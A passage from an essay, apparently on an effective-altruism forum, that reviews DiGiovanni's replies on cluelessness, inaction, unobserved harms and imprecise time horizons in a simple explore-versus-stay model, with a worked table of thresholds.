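DiGiovanni replied in the comments on 7 July that he had never argued for defaulting to inaction. He claims that we have no impartial altruistic reason to favour any intervention over any alternative, including inaction, so someone who defaults to inaction is not following his advice.

The essay had already addressed this reading and argued that it would leave his conclusion with almost no practical force, because an agent free to pick anything might as well pick an ambitious project. DiGiovanni answered that people also have reasons of other kinds. On his view, the donor who can't compare the clinic with its alternatives might put her own family first without making a mistake by impartial standards. That would matter a great deal to anyone who had planned to give the money away.

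He next replied that becoming aware of new considerations is much easier than becoming aware of all the considerations that determine whether an action does more good than harm. In the third model, one visit reveals everything that matters. Suppose instead that working in the good domain also has an effect nobody ever observes, worth between −2 and +2 a step. The value of a step there minus the value of a step at home would then be between −1 and +3. A longer horizon multiplies the unobserved harm along with the benefits, so under some members of the credal set, staying at home would be better however long the horizon was.

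This seems a serious problem for the essay. Its author could reply that staying at home may also have hidden effects, but that would only make the difference between the two more uncertain.

DiGiovanni's last objection was that we don't know the horizon, *T*. If our beliefs about it are imprecise enough, we can't say whether the eventual benefits of exploring outweigh the harm it might do. With *c* at 50 and *p* at 0.15, exploring is better only if *T* is above 289.

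| Steps available | Gain from exploring if *p* = 0.15 | Gain from exploring if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −28 | 85 |
| 289 | 0 | 255 |
| 500 | 32 | 445 |

An agent that can say only that *T* is between 100 and 500 has no verdict on whether to explore. But ordinary uncertainty about the horizon isn't enough to produce this result. The gain from exploring increases linearly with *T*, so if the agent treats *T* and *p* as independent, only the expected value of *T* matters. An agent that gives 100 and 500 steps equal probability expects 300, which is just above the threshold of 289, so it should explore. DiGiovanni's objection therefore works if the agent's beliefs about the expected horizon are imprecise enough to include values below 289.

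The threshold of 289 also depends on the lowest plausible value of *p* and the size of the harm. If the lowest plausible value of *p* were 0.05 instead of 0.15, exploring would need more than 969 steps. If it stayed at 0.15 but the harm were 500, exploring would need more than 2,839. If the harm might have no limit, no horizon would be long enough. The essay answers that abstaining could have unlimited bad consequences too, which would make everything incomparable with everything else. But DiGiovanni can accept that answer, because it is close to his own conclusion.

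In a response on 10 July, dan.pandori accepted that the series doesn't recommend inaction, but still thought that the evidence people gain by acting counts in favour of acting. On this view, more information should also shrink the set of options that nobody can rule out, making arguments from cluelessness less relevant. The remaining disagreement would then be empirical, about how clueless we are about long-term effects and how hard it is to become less clueless.

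Much of the dispute is about whether skill at predicting the near future carries over to the distant future. In the response, DiGiovanni was criticized for seeming unwilling to let good short-term predictions count against his view, and was asked what he could observe tomorrow that would change his mind.

If bad short-term predictions would support DiGiovanni's view, good ones must count against it at least a little, though perhaps very little when effects are slow. The farmer whose pollinators recover slowly would predict his first three unsprayed harvests correctly and still be wrong about the fourth. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, suggested that we might just have to wait 1,000 years or more, but added that many other events in that time could make the results hard to interpret.

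DiGiovanni's own position leaves some room for learning. In *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer thread on the forum, someone asked him why we are clueless. One suggested reason was that we haven't yet developed the relevant theory, and another was that nobody could ever test such a theory, because we never observe the value of the far future and success with nearer substitutes doesn't carry over. He answered on 9 July that he thought the reason was mostly the lack of theory, though he was open to the other explanation. If he is right, more knowledge could in principle end our cluelessness, and he and his critic disagree mainly about how much knowledge that would take. If such a theory can't be tested even indirectly, the problem is closer to the farmer's two options with the well, and exploring for longer wouldn't solve it.
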